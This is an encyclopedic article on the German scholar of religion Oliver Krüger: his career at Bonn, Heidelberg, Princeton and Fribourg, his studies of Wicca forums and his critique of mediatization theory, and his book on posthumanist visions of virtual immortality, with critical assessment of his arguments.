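# Oliver Krüger, scholar of religion: career, research and main publications

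## Training, posts and public role

Oliver Krüger (born 1973) is a German scholar of religion and sociologist. Since 2007 he has held the chair in the study of religion at the University of Fribourg (Freiburg in German) in Switzerland. He writes on religion and the media, how scholars define religion, and transhumanism, the movement to extend and enhance human life through technology. He also writes on what he calls technological posthumanism, visions in which AI and robots replace humans, who live on as computer simulations. His book on these visions came out in German in 2004, in a revised edition in 2019, and in English in 2021 as *Virtual Immortality*.

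His discipline, the study of religion (*Religionswissenschaft*), describes and explains religions historically and socially, without taking a believer's standpoint. Theologians usually work inside a tradition. A Christian theologian can ask whether the dead will rise and what a church ought to teach about it, while a scholar of religion asks who believes this, where the belief came from and how it affects the way they bury their dead. The Marburg Journal of Religion, which has published three of Krüger's articles, makes this distinction in its editorial policy. It accepts empirical and theoretical work on any religion, but not theological discussion within the terms of a single religion or work that promotes one.

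The rule limits only how scholars argue, so they may still talk to anyone. Krüger sat on the advisory board of a Swiss Bishops' Conference working group on new religious movements until 2015, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He has also lectured to Methodist pastors, at church academies and in theology faculties.

In 1894 the University of Fribourg appointed Edmund Hardy (1852–1904) professor of Old Indian literature and comparative study of religion. According to the university's own *30 Jahre Religionswissenschaft an der Universität Freiburg*, his chair counts as the first in the world under the name *Religionswissenschaft*, though Geneva, Amsterdam, Leiden, Paris and Brussels already had chairs in the history of religion. In 2023 Krüger and Ulrich Vollmer edited a journal issue on Hardy, for which Krüger compiled an annotated bibliography and, with Graeme Currie, translated Hardy's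 essay on what the science of religion is.

### From Bonn to Princeton

From 1994, Krüger studied sociology, classical archaeology and religious studies at the University of Bonn. He completed a master's degree in sociology under Werner Gephart in 1999. By then he had worked for two years as an assistant in religious studies, and he wrote his doctoral thesis in that subject under Karl Hoheisel.

In September 2000, early in his doctorate, Krüger spoke at a master class in Konstanz with the sociologists Thomas Luckmann and Ralf Dahrendorf and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Luckmann was a leading figure in the sociology of knowledge, the study of how social conditions shape what people, including scholars, take to be true. Krüger names this approach in the titles of several later works.

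Krüger held a scholarship from 2000 to 2002 from a Heidelberg graduate school on religion and normativity, which the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded. In *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, Krüger (2019) credits both Hoheisel and Gregor Ahn with supervising the thesis. Besides reading books for it, he attended the transhumanists' congress in London in 2000 and questioned two of the authors he was studying, the physicist Frank Tipler and the transhumanist Max More.

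Krüger dates his doctorate to 2003, while Ingram Academic's author note for the English edition gives 2002. He probably completed the thesis in 2002 and received the degree in 2003, since he had already started a research job in Heidelberg in 2002. In 2004 the thesis won the first dissertation prize awarded by the German association for the discipline, then still called the association for the history of religion.

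From 2002 to 2005, Krüger worked at Heidelberg in *Ritualdynamik*, a large research centre on how rituals change, where he studied the modern pagan religion Wicca and its rituals online. The project had a budget of about €220,000. He also led two of the centre's working groups, one on methods and fieldwork and one on agency in ritual. From 2005 to 2007, he researched alternative funerals in the United States at Princeton's Center for the Study of Religion, on a DFG scholarship worth €60,000.

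### The Fribourg chair and the late habilitation

Candidates for a chair at German-speaking universities commonly give a public lecture before the appointment committee. Krüger gave one at Koblenz-Landau in November 2005, for a chair in cultural studies, and another at Fribourg in March 2007, on whether there can be a sociology of spirituality. Fribourg appointed him associate professor that year as Richard Friedli's successor.

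Krüger became a professor before he had a habilitation, the qualification after the doctorate, usually with a second major thesis, that traditionally opens the way to a professorship in German-speaking countries. He completed his at Heidelberg in 2011, four years after getting the professorship, with *Die mediale Religion*, a 520-page study of research on religion and media. Fribourg made him full professor the same year. This order is unusual but permitted, because German and Swiss universities also accept equivalent work in place of a habilitation. Krüger has since written about the problem of the academic career in a 2015 congress talk and a 2016 article on the profession. The talk's title suggests that becoming a professor is very hard and, for women, much harder still.

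After his appointment, Krüger served on the board of the Swiss Society for the Study of Religion from 2007 and was its president from 2011 to 2014. He also headed Fribourg's Department of Social Sciences in 2010 and from 2013 to 2015. From September 2012 to August 2013 he was a research fellow at Morphomata, a centre for advanced study in Cologne, where he gave a lecture on death and burial as a business. Since 2023 he has also curated the coin collection at the university's Bible and Orient Museum, perhaps his closest work to classical archaeology since he left the field.

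### Research projects and doctoral students

Krüger has led four projects with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public research funder. The University of Fribourg's *Forschungsprojekte* lists the exact dates and staff, and the funding amounts come from Krüger's own CV.

| Subject | Dates | Grant (Swiss francs) | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media use and forms of religious community | October 2014 – January 2018 | 375,694 | Fabian Huber, Andrea Rota, Evelyne Felder |
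| Religious change among the Yenish | April 2015 – July 2019 | 444,961 | Sylvia Hobbs, Carla Hagen |
| Ritual and embodiment in contemporary religion and spirituality | September 2020 – June 2025 | 295,479 | Maxime Papaux, Manéli Farahmand |
| "Beyond Pyramids": religion, media and far-right politics in alternative histories | May 2025 – April 2029 | – | Mattias Brand, Bastiaan van Rijn, Lilli Klein |

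The first three grants total just over 1.1 million francs. Christian Giordano led the first two projects with Krüger, and both contributed to doctoral theses. Huber wrote on media practice among Jehovah's Witnesses and in the Vineyard churches, a charismatic Protestant network. Hagen wrote on the Yenish, a traditionally itinerant minority in Switzerland and neighbouring countries. Hagen's book on them combines archival research with biographical interviews. According to its publisher, Seismo (2025), the archives show that people saw the Yenish as a special breed of human, a view rooted in older hostility to "gypsies". The interviews show how the trauma of persecution still shapes the way Yenish people see the world and religion.

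Krüger's newest project, "Beyond Pyramids", runs until 2029. It is about alternative histories, which are, roughly, accounts of the past that reject the views of academic historians and archaeologists. The pyramids are a common subject of these accounts. The project combines Krüger's older interests in archaeology, media and religion outside the churches with a kind of party politics that he had not studied in a large project before.

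Eleven doctoral theses and two habilitations were completed under Krüger between 2011 and 2026, according to the University of Fribourg's list *Dissertationen & Habilitationen*. Their subjects include motorcyclists' pilgrimages, near-death experiences, biodynamic farming and, most recently, Alice Küng's study of religion in the diversity policies of large Swiss companies. Several theses from Friedli's time are much closer to theology, such as one on adapting the Christian concept of God to Rwanda and another on the mission of women in the Church. But Friedli's last doctoral students were already doing sociology, on Adventists and on Muslims in Switzerland, so Krüger continued the shift from theology to sociology more than he started it. To judge by the titles, none of the thirteen works is about posthumanism, the subject of Krüger's own doctorate.

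### Two journals

In 2005 Krüger helped found *Online – Heidelberg Journal of Religions on the Internet*, a free electronic journal, and he co-edited it until 2020. He edited its first issue, on theory and method, when research on religion online was still new. He worked on a 2019 issue on religion, media and community with Andrea Rota, who had completed a doctorate under him in 2011 and then joined his media project.

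Rota was also among the founders of Krüger's second journal, *AЯGOS*, which has appeared since 2022 and publishes in German, English, French and Italian. *A New Journal in the Study of Religion* (Kirsch, Krüger and colleagues, 2022) explains why the journal takes on the extra work of publishing in four languages. The discipline has many more journals than it did fifty years ago, but most now publish in only one language, whereas most of the earlier ones published in several. Rankings and impact scores push authors towards English, since most high-ranking journals are in English. The editors accept that a common language is useful, but they object that ideas cross language borders slowly and selectively, so that French or Italian scholars and their English- or German-speaking colleagues can take decades to notice each other's debates on theory and method, if they ever do. Most of the founders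 had worked in Swiss universities, where these academic cultures exist side by side but have little contact.

Their remedy is to publish translations of both classics and new work in a peer-reviewed journal that charges neither readers nor authors. They argue that author fees would mix commercial interests with judgements of quality. The English version of Hardy's essay is one of these translations. The reversed Я in the journal's name stands for scholars' reflection on their own ways of knowing, and the name refers both to the Argonauts' ship and to the giant Argos, who saw in all directions.

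The diagnosis is reasonable, though one small journal can't do much about the incentives it describes. Krüger's own publishing reflects those incentives. He published his main theoretical article of 2022 in English in *Numen*, an established international journal. In *Publikationen & Vorträge*, he lists a German piece on the same paradigm change as forthcoming in *AЯGOS*.

### Writing and speaking for the public

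Since July 2017 Krüger has written a blog called *Zeitlupe* ("slow motion") for the *taz*, a left-leaning Berlin daily. IxTheo's library record gives its subtitle as notes on society, media and religion. Swiss public radio interviewed him in December 2004 about family and ritual in Asian religions and in March 2006 about posthumanism, and he was a studio guest in October 2016 for its day of programmes on humans and machines. He has also spoken on Vatican Radio and on German and local Swiss stations, mostly about media, funerals, posthumanism and religion in general. In December 2021 the Swiss Reformed news site ref.ch published an interview with him under a headline about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. In 2019 he gave a talk at a school in Bern on how big the universe is.

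Krüger can be blunt about current affairs. In the foreword to the 2019 edition of his book, he contrasted the expectation of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's American followers that a superintelligence will soon arrive with conditions in the United States. He wrote that life expectancy was falling for the third year running because of the drug crisis, that the government denied findings on climate change, and that teenage pregnancies stood at a record high. He concluded that progress is not a mathematical quantity and depends on social developments and on how a society's knowledge is structured.

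The life expectancy figure is right, but the one on teenage pregnancy is wrong. The US rate was near its lowest on record, after falling for most of the previous quarter-century. The argument still holds, because one clear reversal is enough to show that not everything improves as technology does. It is weaker against the narrower claim that computing power grows exponentially, which can be true even while life expectancy falls.

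RelBib's bibliographic record *Krüger, Oliver 1973-* lists "The Mechanical Turk", on the story of transcendence that people tell about artificial intelligence, among his newest publications. The University of Fribourg (2026) listed a lecture course by Krüger for spring 2026, taught in English, on politics, religion and culture "from censorship to algorithms". The university has also announced a lecture course by him on religion and politics in the United Kingdom and Ireland for spring 2027.

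In November 2023 and again in December 2024, Krüger gave a lecture on religion in a university series on the digital society. According to the University of Fribourg's summary, he argued that religious communities have their own ways of handling digital media, and that some religious norms, such as the ban on nudity, become a moral code for everyone online. He also argued that transhumanists and posthumanists build digital media, and above all the AI they hope for, into a cosmic history of salvation. The nudity example is suggestive but not conclusive, because platforms also ban nudity to satisfy advertisers and app stores. To show that a religious norm is at work, one would have to trace how it got into the platforms' rules.

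## Religion, media and the definition of religion

In the 1990s, many people expected the internet to free believers from religious authorities, because anyone could now read secret teachings, contradict a priest or publish a ritual. At Heidelberg, Krüger tested this expectation by studying a religion with an unusually strict hierarchy. He later examined where the expectation had come from and why so many scholars shared it.

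### Witches online

In the older branches of Wicca, the modern religion of witchcraft, members rise through fixed ranks, learn the rituals step by step and may attend the higher ones only after the right initiation. Beginners could bypass this system online, where many Wiccan websites carried a self-initiation ritual that the practitioner David Sands had invented in 1997.

The Heidelberg team started work in July 2002. Kerstin Radde studied witches' personal homepages, and Krüger studied German discussion forums, where he analysed 22 discussions of rituals and later held eleven interviews with twelve users. In *Discovering the Invisible Internet* (2005), Krüger reported that no institution controlled what people wrote about rituals, but that new hierarchies had formed on the forums. Most of the discussions were disputes about the correct way to perform a ritual. On the forum Hexen-Online,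 users who posted more gained a higher rank, which the site displayed as a plastic, silver or golden cauldron.

Most of the article discusses what researchers can't see on a screen. In January 2005 Krüger searched for "religion" on three search engines. A site run by a Christian minister ranked first on Google, sixth on AltaVista and twelfth on Yahoo. A scholar who samples the top results is therefore partly studying the ranking software. The search word matters too. Krüger looked for people who talked about rituals, whatever they believed. Half of his interviewees saw themselves as druids, pagans or curious beginners, and he would have missed them if he had asked for witches.

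Moderators also remove evidence. One interviewee said the webmaster of a witches' forum deleted a lively discussion of angels because the subject seemed too Christian. Some forum users are also invented. One man ran about 15 characters on Hexen-Online and had them talk to each other. Other users thought he was mentally ill, but Krüger considered the behaviour rational because the invented conversations made the man look popular and could raise his rank.

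All the interviewees wanted to meet other witches in person, and several cared more about this than about religion. Someone who had only read the forums could easily have taken them for isolated individuals, each assembling a private faith. The sample was only twelve people, and people who agree to an interview may be more sociable than those who only read the forums. But Krüger's advice to combine online research with interviews and surveys doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Routledge reprinted *Discovering the Invisible Internet* in 2018 in a collection on research methods. AltaVista had closed by then, but fake accounts and unseen moderation still existed.

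### Where scholars get their views of media

*Die mediale Religion* (2012), Krüger's habilitation thesis, examines what scholars of religion assume about media and where those assumptions come from. Krüger argues that religions have been judging media for thousands of years, and that scholars inherit these judgements from the religions they study.

*The 'Logic' of Mediatization Theory in Religion* (Krüger 2018) draws several examples from the book. Ancient Egyptians already had theories about holy writing, which Judaism, Christianity and Islam took up. In the nineteenth century the Oxford scholar Friedrich Max Müller made "book religions" an academic category. From the 1970s, German Protestant authors attacked the mass media as an idolatrous *Medienreligion* that worshipped pleasure and consumption. A scholar who treats print as serious and television as shallow may be repeating a religious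 judgement without noticing. Krüger therefore wants researchers to apply the sociology of knowledge to themselves as well as to the people they study.

In a 2015 study of Jehovah's Witnesses on radio and the internet, Krüger and Andrea Rota ask what the group itself thinks a medium is for. The Witnesses have published a magazine since 1879. In 1914 they produced a combined film and slide show about creation, and ten years later they began broadcasting on radio. They gave up radio as political tensions grew, then praised gramophones and cars with loudspeakers as the best tools for their mission. They ignored television altogether and the internet for about fifteen years. After 2010 they went digital quickly, and in 2014 their governing body started a monthly streamed television programme.

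Jehovah's Witnesses dropped some media and skipped others, while consistently putting great effort into print. Their history therefore doesn't fit the simple view that each new medium adds to the old ones and makes a group more dependent on media. Their two magazines had circulations of 62 and 60 million copies when Krüger summarised the study. He concludes that the Witnesses are no more "mediatized" than they were twenty years earlier, unless one counts digital media as somehow more media than paper. He is right about quantity, but a new medium may still have changed what the group says or how its leaders present themselves. The governing body's own television programme is a possible example.

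### The case against mediatization theory

Mediatization theory describes this kind of change. Its best-known version for religion comes from Stig Hjarvard, a media scholar at the University of Copenhagen. He argues that in the twentieth century the media became an institution in their own right, serving the general public instead of a party or a church. Politicians and bishops then needed the media to reach people and had to adapt to the "logic of the media", which is roughly how editors and producers choose, shape and sell their material.

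In a 2012 chapter, Hjarvard distinguished religious organisations' own media, journalism about religion, and "banal religion", his term for religious elements in entertainment, such as the magic in fantasy films. He argued that the organisations' own media play only a marginal part in the public image of religion. In his view, journalists and entertainers shape most of it for their own reasons, and they encourage both criticism of the churches and private mixtures of belief. The theory doesn't require churches to stop speaking publicly or people to stop believing, and it is strong for a country like Denmark, where few people regularly hear a sermon but nearly everyone watches television.

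Krüger rejects all the premises of mediatization theory. He first objects that its supporters disagree about when mediatization began. Friedrich Krotz places the start at the beginning of human culture, Hjarvard places it at the arrival of radio, and Knut Lundby dates it to the 1980s in Norway. Nick Couldry and Andreas Hepp draw a curve of media inventions that rises from 1430. This disagreement doesn't refute the theory, since historians also disagree about when industrialisation began. Krüger's objection to Hjarvard's date is better. Newspapers, pamphlets and encyclopedias had opened public debate two centuries before radio, and radio served the state in Nazi Germany, Franco's Spain and the Soviet Union.

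Supporters of mediatization theory also don't measure the growth they assume. Krüger cites a long-running German survey in which average daily media use rose from 3 hours 14 minutes in 1964 to 10 hours in 2005, then fell to 9 hours 26 minutes in 2015. The fall is small compared with the threefold rise. A more important problem is that later rounds of the survey included media that the early ones had left out, which accounts for part of the rise. But hours of use are a poor measure of whether a church has adapted to television. In *The Communicative Figurations of Mediatized Worlds* (2020, first published in 2013), Hepp proposes studying mediatization at a single point in time as well as over time. Single-point studies of one school or one stock exchange don't depend on evidence of growth, but they can't support sweeping claims about modernity either.

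Krüger also objects that Hjarvard treats the decline of religion as a settled part of modernisation, even though the United States is both modern and religious. In *The Mediatized Conditions of Contemporary Religion*, Lövheim and Hjarvard (2019) connect the theory to religious change within Europe. This deals with the American example but makes the theory a regional one.

Krüger's most concrete dispute with Hjarvard is over banal religion. Hjarvard relies on a 2005 Danish internet survey that asked 1,007 people whether popular stories had increased their interest in religious issues. He gave percentages only for people who knew each story, and Krüger recalculated them for all respondents.

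| Story | People who knew it | More interested in religious issues, of those who knew it | More interested, of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 588 | 4.5% | 3% |
| Dan Brown's novels | 350 | 53.5% | 19% |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | 716 | 7.2% | 5% |
| *World of Warcraft* | 133 | 7.1% | 1% |

Krüger's tables mistakenly give the share who didn't know Dan Brown as 77%, which makes the columns add up to more than 100%. His text has the correct figure, 65%. The error doesn't affect the figures above.

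Krüger calls Hjarvard's procedure invalid, which is too harsh, because the two calculations answer different questions. One should leave out people who never read a novel to find out what it does to its readers, but include them to find out how far novels have changed a society's view of religion. Hjarvard makes claims about society, so he should have used Krüger's denominator. But Krüger's conclusion that popular media have a minimal effect doesn't follow. If one author made almost a fifth of respondents more interested in religious issues, that is a large effect. Krüger replies that the novels are about a conspiracy in the Catholic Church, so the result is close to circular, and that interest may well mean hostility. Hjarvard could accept the last point, since he expects the media to encourage criticism of the churches. The survey doesn't show that entertainment has taken over the churches'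 role as a moral and spiritual guide, which is the claim Hjarvard most needed it to support.

Krüger adds that religion as entertainment is not new. Apuleius wrote a comic novel about mystery cults in the second century, and in 1898 Georges Méliès filmed the temptation of Saint Anthony as a comedy with camera tricks. Krüger suspects that the complaint about banal religion comes from Protestant attacks on the sale of religious goods. He may be right, but a theological origin would not make the complaint false.

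Krüger collected his own evidence against the idea that media and religion are separate systems. German law gives the large churches airtime on public stations and seats on the bodies that supervise them. In the summer of 2017 he asked the religion desks of these stations about their staff. Of 30 full-time editors, 16 had a degree in theology, and only one had studied any journalism. This is a problem for a theory about Europe, because a reporter with a theology degree is hardly an outsider to the church. It is weaker evidence against media logic, because a degree doesn't show how editors choose stories, and Hjarvard would predict that theologians working in television learn to make good television.

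Finally, Krüger disputes the claim, mainly Hepp's, that media are detaching religion from place. Buddhism crossed Asia and Judaism spread around the Mediterranean long before electronic media. Krüger traces the idea that believers were once rooted in one village to the sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies's nostalgic contrast of community and society in 1887. He admits that religion travelled more slowly before electronic media, and the old examples can't show whether the difference in speed amounts to a difference in kind.

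Krüger calls mediatization theory a "row of shaky dominos" and says that the twentieth century could just as well be called the age of the refrigerator, which also changed work, health and family life. In his view, people change religion, and media only give them options. Yet his own forum research points to something very like media logic. In 2005 he suggested that a homepage might offer Wiccan rituals alongside Santería, an Afro-Cuban religion, because the mixture attracts more visitors. If so, competition for attention was changing how people presented their religion. His critique succeeds against mediatization as a grand account of modernity, but not against a more modest version of the theory. Researchers still use the theory. The entry on it in the Danish media encyclopedia Medie- og kommunikationsleksikon recommends work from as late as 2023.

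### From the noosphere to the internet

Krüger also studied the history of the hopes he had tested on the witches' forums. He presented this work in his trial lecture at Koblenz-Landau in 2005, published it as "Gaia, God, and the Internet" in 2007 and returned to the subject in 2015.

It begins with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard held that evolution had first covered the earth with life and was now covering it with thought. He called this layer the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind, and expected human minds to grow together in it as communication became denser. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, a Catholic convert, cited the noosphere in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), where he argued that electronic media were turning the world into a "global village". McLuhan kept the idea of a humanity joined by technology, which did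 not depend on Teilhard's theology. Internet enthusiasts later drew on this idea to explain what the internet was for. Some added Gaia, the chemist James Lovelock's idea that the earth and its living things regulate themselves as one system.

Krüger argues that part of the early research on religion online adopted this utopian idea of an organic, democratic community. A scholar who believed in it would notice when believers contradicted a priest but overlook the golden cauldrons. The history of the idea explains why these scholars found the hope so natural, but it doesn't prove them wrong, since the internet might have turned out as the people Teilhard influenced hoped. The evidence against that hope comes from the forum study.

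### From essence to relation

Krüger also studied encyclopedias as media, examining in a 2017 article how German reference works define religion. His *From an Aristotelian Ordo Essendi to Relation* (2022) draws on this material, which spans about three centuries, to explain why the study of religion now has so many topics and "turns".

According to Krüger, the older works followed a pattern that goes back to Aristotle, who defined things by their essence. In these works, scholars looked for the original meaning of the Latin word *religio*, named an essence such as God or the holy, and sorted religions into types. This approach puts the holy at the centre and makes it easy to rank religions by how close they come to it. Many scholars now study how people interact and communicate about religion in changing circumstances, and ask what religion does instead of what it is. Krüger calls this a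 relational paradigm, drawing on Thomas Kuhn's idea that a science sometimes replaces its whole framework of questions and methods.

Gilhus (2024), in *Fra et relativistisk til et relasjonelt paradigme*, reports that Krüger's own example is sacred texts. Scholars once credited them with a fixed meaning and influence, and now study how both change with the people who read them. The deleted discussion of angels shows the difference even more clearly. If religion is essentially belief in superhuman beings, then talk of angels and talk of pagan goddesses are both religion, and the deletion was arbitrary. On a relational account, the webmaster was defining witchcraft by distinguishing it from Christianity, and the users who had started the discussion drew the line somewhere else. What counted as pagan on that forum depended on a rival religion and on who could delete posts. A testable implication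 of this account is that pagans should argue less about angels where Christianity is not the dominant religion around them.

One objection is that a discipline needs a definition to pick out its subject. Without one, it is hard to explain why scholars of religion should study the witches and not football fans, who also have rituals, rivals and moderators. Gilhus describes a radical answer from Niels Reeh, who wants to leave religion undefined and start from the fact that religions have always defined themselves against other religions. But Reeh still has to know which groups are religions before he can compare them. Bergunder (2018) argues more convincingly that general concepts are products of history and that scholars need them anyway. Jürgen Mohn likewise proposes a working concept of religion that scholars keep separate from what believers and the public mean by the word.

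A working definition of this kind is compatible with Krüger's approach, and he has needed one himself. He chose his forums because people there discussed rituals "in the field of witches, neo-paganism or magic", a rough definition that he then let his interviewees correct. However, he has good reason to reject treating such a definition as a discovery about what religion really is.

The claim that all this amounts to a paradigm is more doubtful. Volkhard Krech, who also favours a relational approach, hesitates to use the word "paradigm" and warns that "relational" is becoming a buzzword. Gilhus sees a good case for a revolution if the new work is compared with the older search for the holy, but finds that scholars use "relational" for a theory, a method, a turn and a property of religion. Krüger chose the term because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular theory. This makes it easy to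 accept, but a paradigm in Kuhn's sense is supposed to guide how research is done. His evidence is also narrower than his claim, since German encyclopedias show how scholars summed up their subject for readers but reveal much less about how they did their research. Krüger has since applied the approach to predictions about the future of humanity.

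## Virtual immortality and the critique of posthumanism

In his best-known book, Krüger asks how people at the end of the twentieth century came to hope for eternal life inside a computer. The 2004 version was his prize-winning dissertation, subtitled "The Visions of Posthumanism". He reworked it in 2017 and 2018 for the open-access edition of 2019, whose subtitle refers to God, evolution and the singularity, a predicted moment when superhuman machine intelligence permanently changes human life. Ali Jones and Paul Knight then translated a shorter, updated text into English as *Virtual Immortality* (2021).

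The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main reason the book changed. Nobody Krüger talked to at the London transhumanist congress of 2000 had heard of Kurzweil, and Krüger wondered whether Kurzweil belonged in the study at all. Around 2008 Krüger suspected that the phenomenon would fade, because several of its organisations had dissolved. But Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller on the singularity and the Singularity University he co-founded in 2008 revived the debate. The 2019 edition therefore has much more on the singularity and superintelligence. Krüger cut the material on androids and shortened the media theory. He also added a directory of 34 people, which leaves out Frank Tipler although he is one of the book's four main subjects.

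### Transhumanists and posthumanists

Academics also use "posthumanism" for a school of cultural criticism that goes back to Donna Haraway's cyborg manifesto of 1985. Its members doubt that rational, perfectible "man" deserves his place at the centre of the world. Krüger sets this school aside and studies technological posthumanists, who want the perfection that the critics distrust, and who expect machines to achieve it.

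Krüger distinguishes technological posthumanists from transhumanists, whose movement began in California in the 1960s with the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, the psychologist Timothy Leary and Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics. Transhumanists seek to lengthen life and improve thinking through practical means such as diets, drugs, prostheses and genetic selection. Humans are still the ones who develop, however strange the result. In 1972 Ettinger imagined people with armoured skin, built-in weapons and tons of brain tissue to hold their memories. In technological posthumanism, which dates from the mid-1980s, machines take over evolution instead. Most transhumanists therefore use "posthuman" to mean a perfected human, while posthumanists use it to mean a wholly artificial mind.

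Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!"*, introduces the four main posthumanists. The roboticist Hans Moravec was the first scientist to describe a procedure for moving a mind into a computer, in *Mind Children* (1988). Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, supplied the view of humans as information-processing machines. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist in New Orleans, expects gigantic computers to house humanity after the sun burns out, and he identifies the end state of the universe with God. Kurzweil, a former student of Minsky's, is the hardest to classify because he also writes self-help books on living longer. Krüger counts him as a posthumanist because his vision centres on technology more than on humanity. Not all sources distinguish posthumanists from transhumanists in the same way. The publisher's description of *Virtual Immortality* lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom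 among the posthumanists, while Krüger's own directory lists him as an initiator of the transhumanist movement.

Krüger bases the distinction partly on a historical claim that before the early 2000s the four did not refer to the transhumanist movement or its themes in any way. This is wrong about Moravec. In spring 1994 he spoke at Extro 1, the first conference of the Extropy Institute, led by the transhumanist Max More, and his paper "The Age of Robots" is in the proceedings. Krüger's book contains other evidence against the claim. Like Leary, Moravec and Minsky were early members of the L5 Society, a space colonisation club founded in 1975. Minsky also taught several later transhumanists, including the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler.

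Krüger's experience in London gives his argument little support, because it suggests that transhumanists had overlooked Kurzweil, not that Kurzweil had overlooked them. The weaker claim that the four developed their ideas largely outside the movement is still plausible. The distinction doesn't depend on this history, since Ettinger and Moravec differ on whether humans or machines carry evolution forward.

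### From the camcorder to the upload

Krüger defines virtuality as "the availability of the unavailable". Media simulate the sight and sound of things that are out of reach in time, in space or physically, whether those things are real or invented. In 1998 Krüger stood at the edge of a crowd in Bonn while Chancellor Helmut Kohl gave an election speech. Kohl was too far away to see well, but he was much clearer on the small camcorder screen of a tourist filming in front of Krüger. Since Kohl was really there and the screen only made him seem closer, Krüger concludes that the virtual is not the opposite of the real.

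Krüger accepts that this very broad definition covers his own glasses. His argument about immortality depends on a narrower case, recordings of people. A film star stays young on screen and can die in one film and return in the next. Krüger quotes the cultural theorist Thomas Macho, who called television sets "picture coffins" because so many of the people on them are dead. Viewers often can't tell who is dead, which in Krüger's view hides death from them, but they also see real people die and only the images remain.

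He then turns to the philosopher Günther Anders, who visited a technology exhibition in 1942 and noticed what he took to be a new kind of shame. Anders called this embarrassment at the high quality of things people have made themselves Promethean shame. Machines keep improving, while the body stays as it was. Products also have a sort of immortality, since an identical copy can replace a broken one. Anders thought people took so many pictures of themselves partly to get "spare pieces" of their own. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* notes that this shame is unusual because a person can feel it without another human or a god looking on.

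Anders had a theory of machines and a theory of television but barely connected them. Krüger connects them by proposing that people can feel Promethean shame towards recorded and simulated humans as well as machines. People compare their ageing bodies with images that don't age, and technological posthumanists offer to turn them into something like those images.

An image doesn't think, so the argument also depends on a theory of what a person is. Krüger traces that theory to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which he says led posthumanists to measure life by how well it processes information. He credits the writer Franz Rottensteiner with making this connection in 1997. *Oliver Krüger, Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* (Perez and van Rijn, 2022) summarises his longer history of the idea, in which a materialist reading of Descartes makes the brain's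 information processing the essence of being human. Combined with nineteenth-century ideas of evolution and eugenics, this view suggests that a better information processor is a better human.

In Moravec's version of uploading, a robot surgeon scans the brain layer by layer, writes a program that behaves like each layer, and removes the tissue once the program has taken over. The patient survives this procedure if a person is a pattern of information, but is killed and replaced by a close copy if a person is a living body.

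Krüger thinks the promise of survival is essential to posthumanism, and he finds it unimaginable that humans would otherwise devise a philosophy in favour of their own replacement. This is too strong, because the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had much sympathy for the "Cosmists" he described in *The Artilect War* (2005), who would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction. But Krüger is probably right that far fewer people would find posthumanism attractive without the promise of immortality.

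### How good is the evidence for shame?

The step about shame is the most original part of the argument and the least secure. Krüger's main evidence is the close resemblance between Anders's sentences from 1956 and posthumanist writings of thirty years later. Ettinger, who called humanity a disease and wrote that "to be born human is an affliction", is an even better example than the four posthumanists. But the resemblance shows only that these writers share Anders's low opinion of the body. Someone who feared death or liked designing things could have written the same sentences without feeling shame.

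Anders's explanation also fits the posthumanists badly. He argues that modern workers feel inferior to machines partly because they didn't make them and can take no pride in them. But Minsky and Moravec did make machines, and Moravec's name for the robots of the future, our "mind children", sounds more like parental pride. Three of the four worked with computers for a living, so they had an obvious reason to compare minds with machines without the influence of film stars.

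Timing is also a problem for the shame explanation. Photography and film are much older than posthumanism, and almost everyone sees recorded people every day, yet Krüger says that very few people share the posthumanist view. He answers that media experiences make such an interpretation possible but don't compel it. This is sensible and fits his general view that people decide what to do with media, but it also means that shame can't explain why Moravec became a posthumanist and most television viewers did not. Interviews or diaries might show whether posthumanists ever felt inferior to images of people. Without such evidence, cybernetics explains more than shame does, since it accounts for both when posthumanism arose and the professions of its main authors.

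### Cryonics and the American funeral

Ettinger proposed freezing the dead, an older technical answer to death, in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Krüger treats it as part of transhumanism and notes that it could fit well with uploading, since a frozen person might wake up in a century that can make minds immortal. He gives the subject its own chapter, between those on immortality in science fiction and technological immortality.

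He has also discussed cryonics as part of American funeral culture, which he studied at Princeton after the first edition. The comparison makes cryonics look less exotic, because American undertakers have long embalmed the dead routinely, so paying a company to preserve a body was already normal when Ettinger wrote. But embalming keeps a body presentable for the mourners, usually for a few days, while cryonics keeps it for the dead person's own later use. With cryonics, the living are meant to see the death as a long interruption rather than accept it, as a funeral helps them do.

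Even cryonics enthusiasts may prefer older funeral customs for themselves. Leary took a keen interest in cryonics in his last years but chose cremation. Max More, by contrast, became head of the cryonics company Alcor in 2011.

### The dream of ageing men

Krüger writes in his introduction that he doesn't intend a philosophical evaluation of posthumanism, but his last chapter is a sharp critique of it. Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil describe a virtual paradise of eternal youth, wealth and superhuman sex with superhuman playmates, free from disease and paternity. Krüger compares this paradise to the heaven of gangster rap and calls it a banal dream of ageing men.

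Inken Prohl (2023), a scholar of religion at Heidelberg, thinks Krüger is too mild. He says he is far from intending to call post- and transhumanists misogynists, and she asks, in effect, what else they are. She argues that the sexual fantasies are only the visible part of the misogyny, and that the visions also idealise control and problem-solving, which people associate with men, and treat the body and its feelings, which people associate with women, as something to escape. Only three of the 34 people in Krüger's directory are women, which supports her concern. The sexual fantasies are better evidence than her broader argument, because many women also want to control disease and avoid dying, and that wish isn't misogynistic just because men have written most of the books about it.

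Krüger also accuses the posthumanists of Eurocentrism because they treat a European and American idea of progress as the destiny of the whole species. Perez and van Rijn report that he blames the posthumanists' social naivety and links to eugenics for the movement's mostly white male membership. But Krüger himself says that eugenics, though important to many transhumanists, plays no part in technological posthumanism, so the eugenics charge shouldn't count against Moravec or Minsky.

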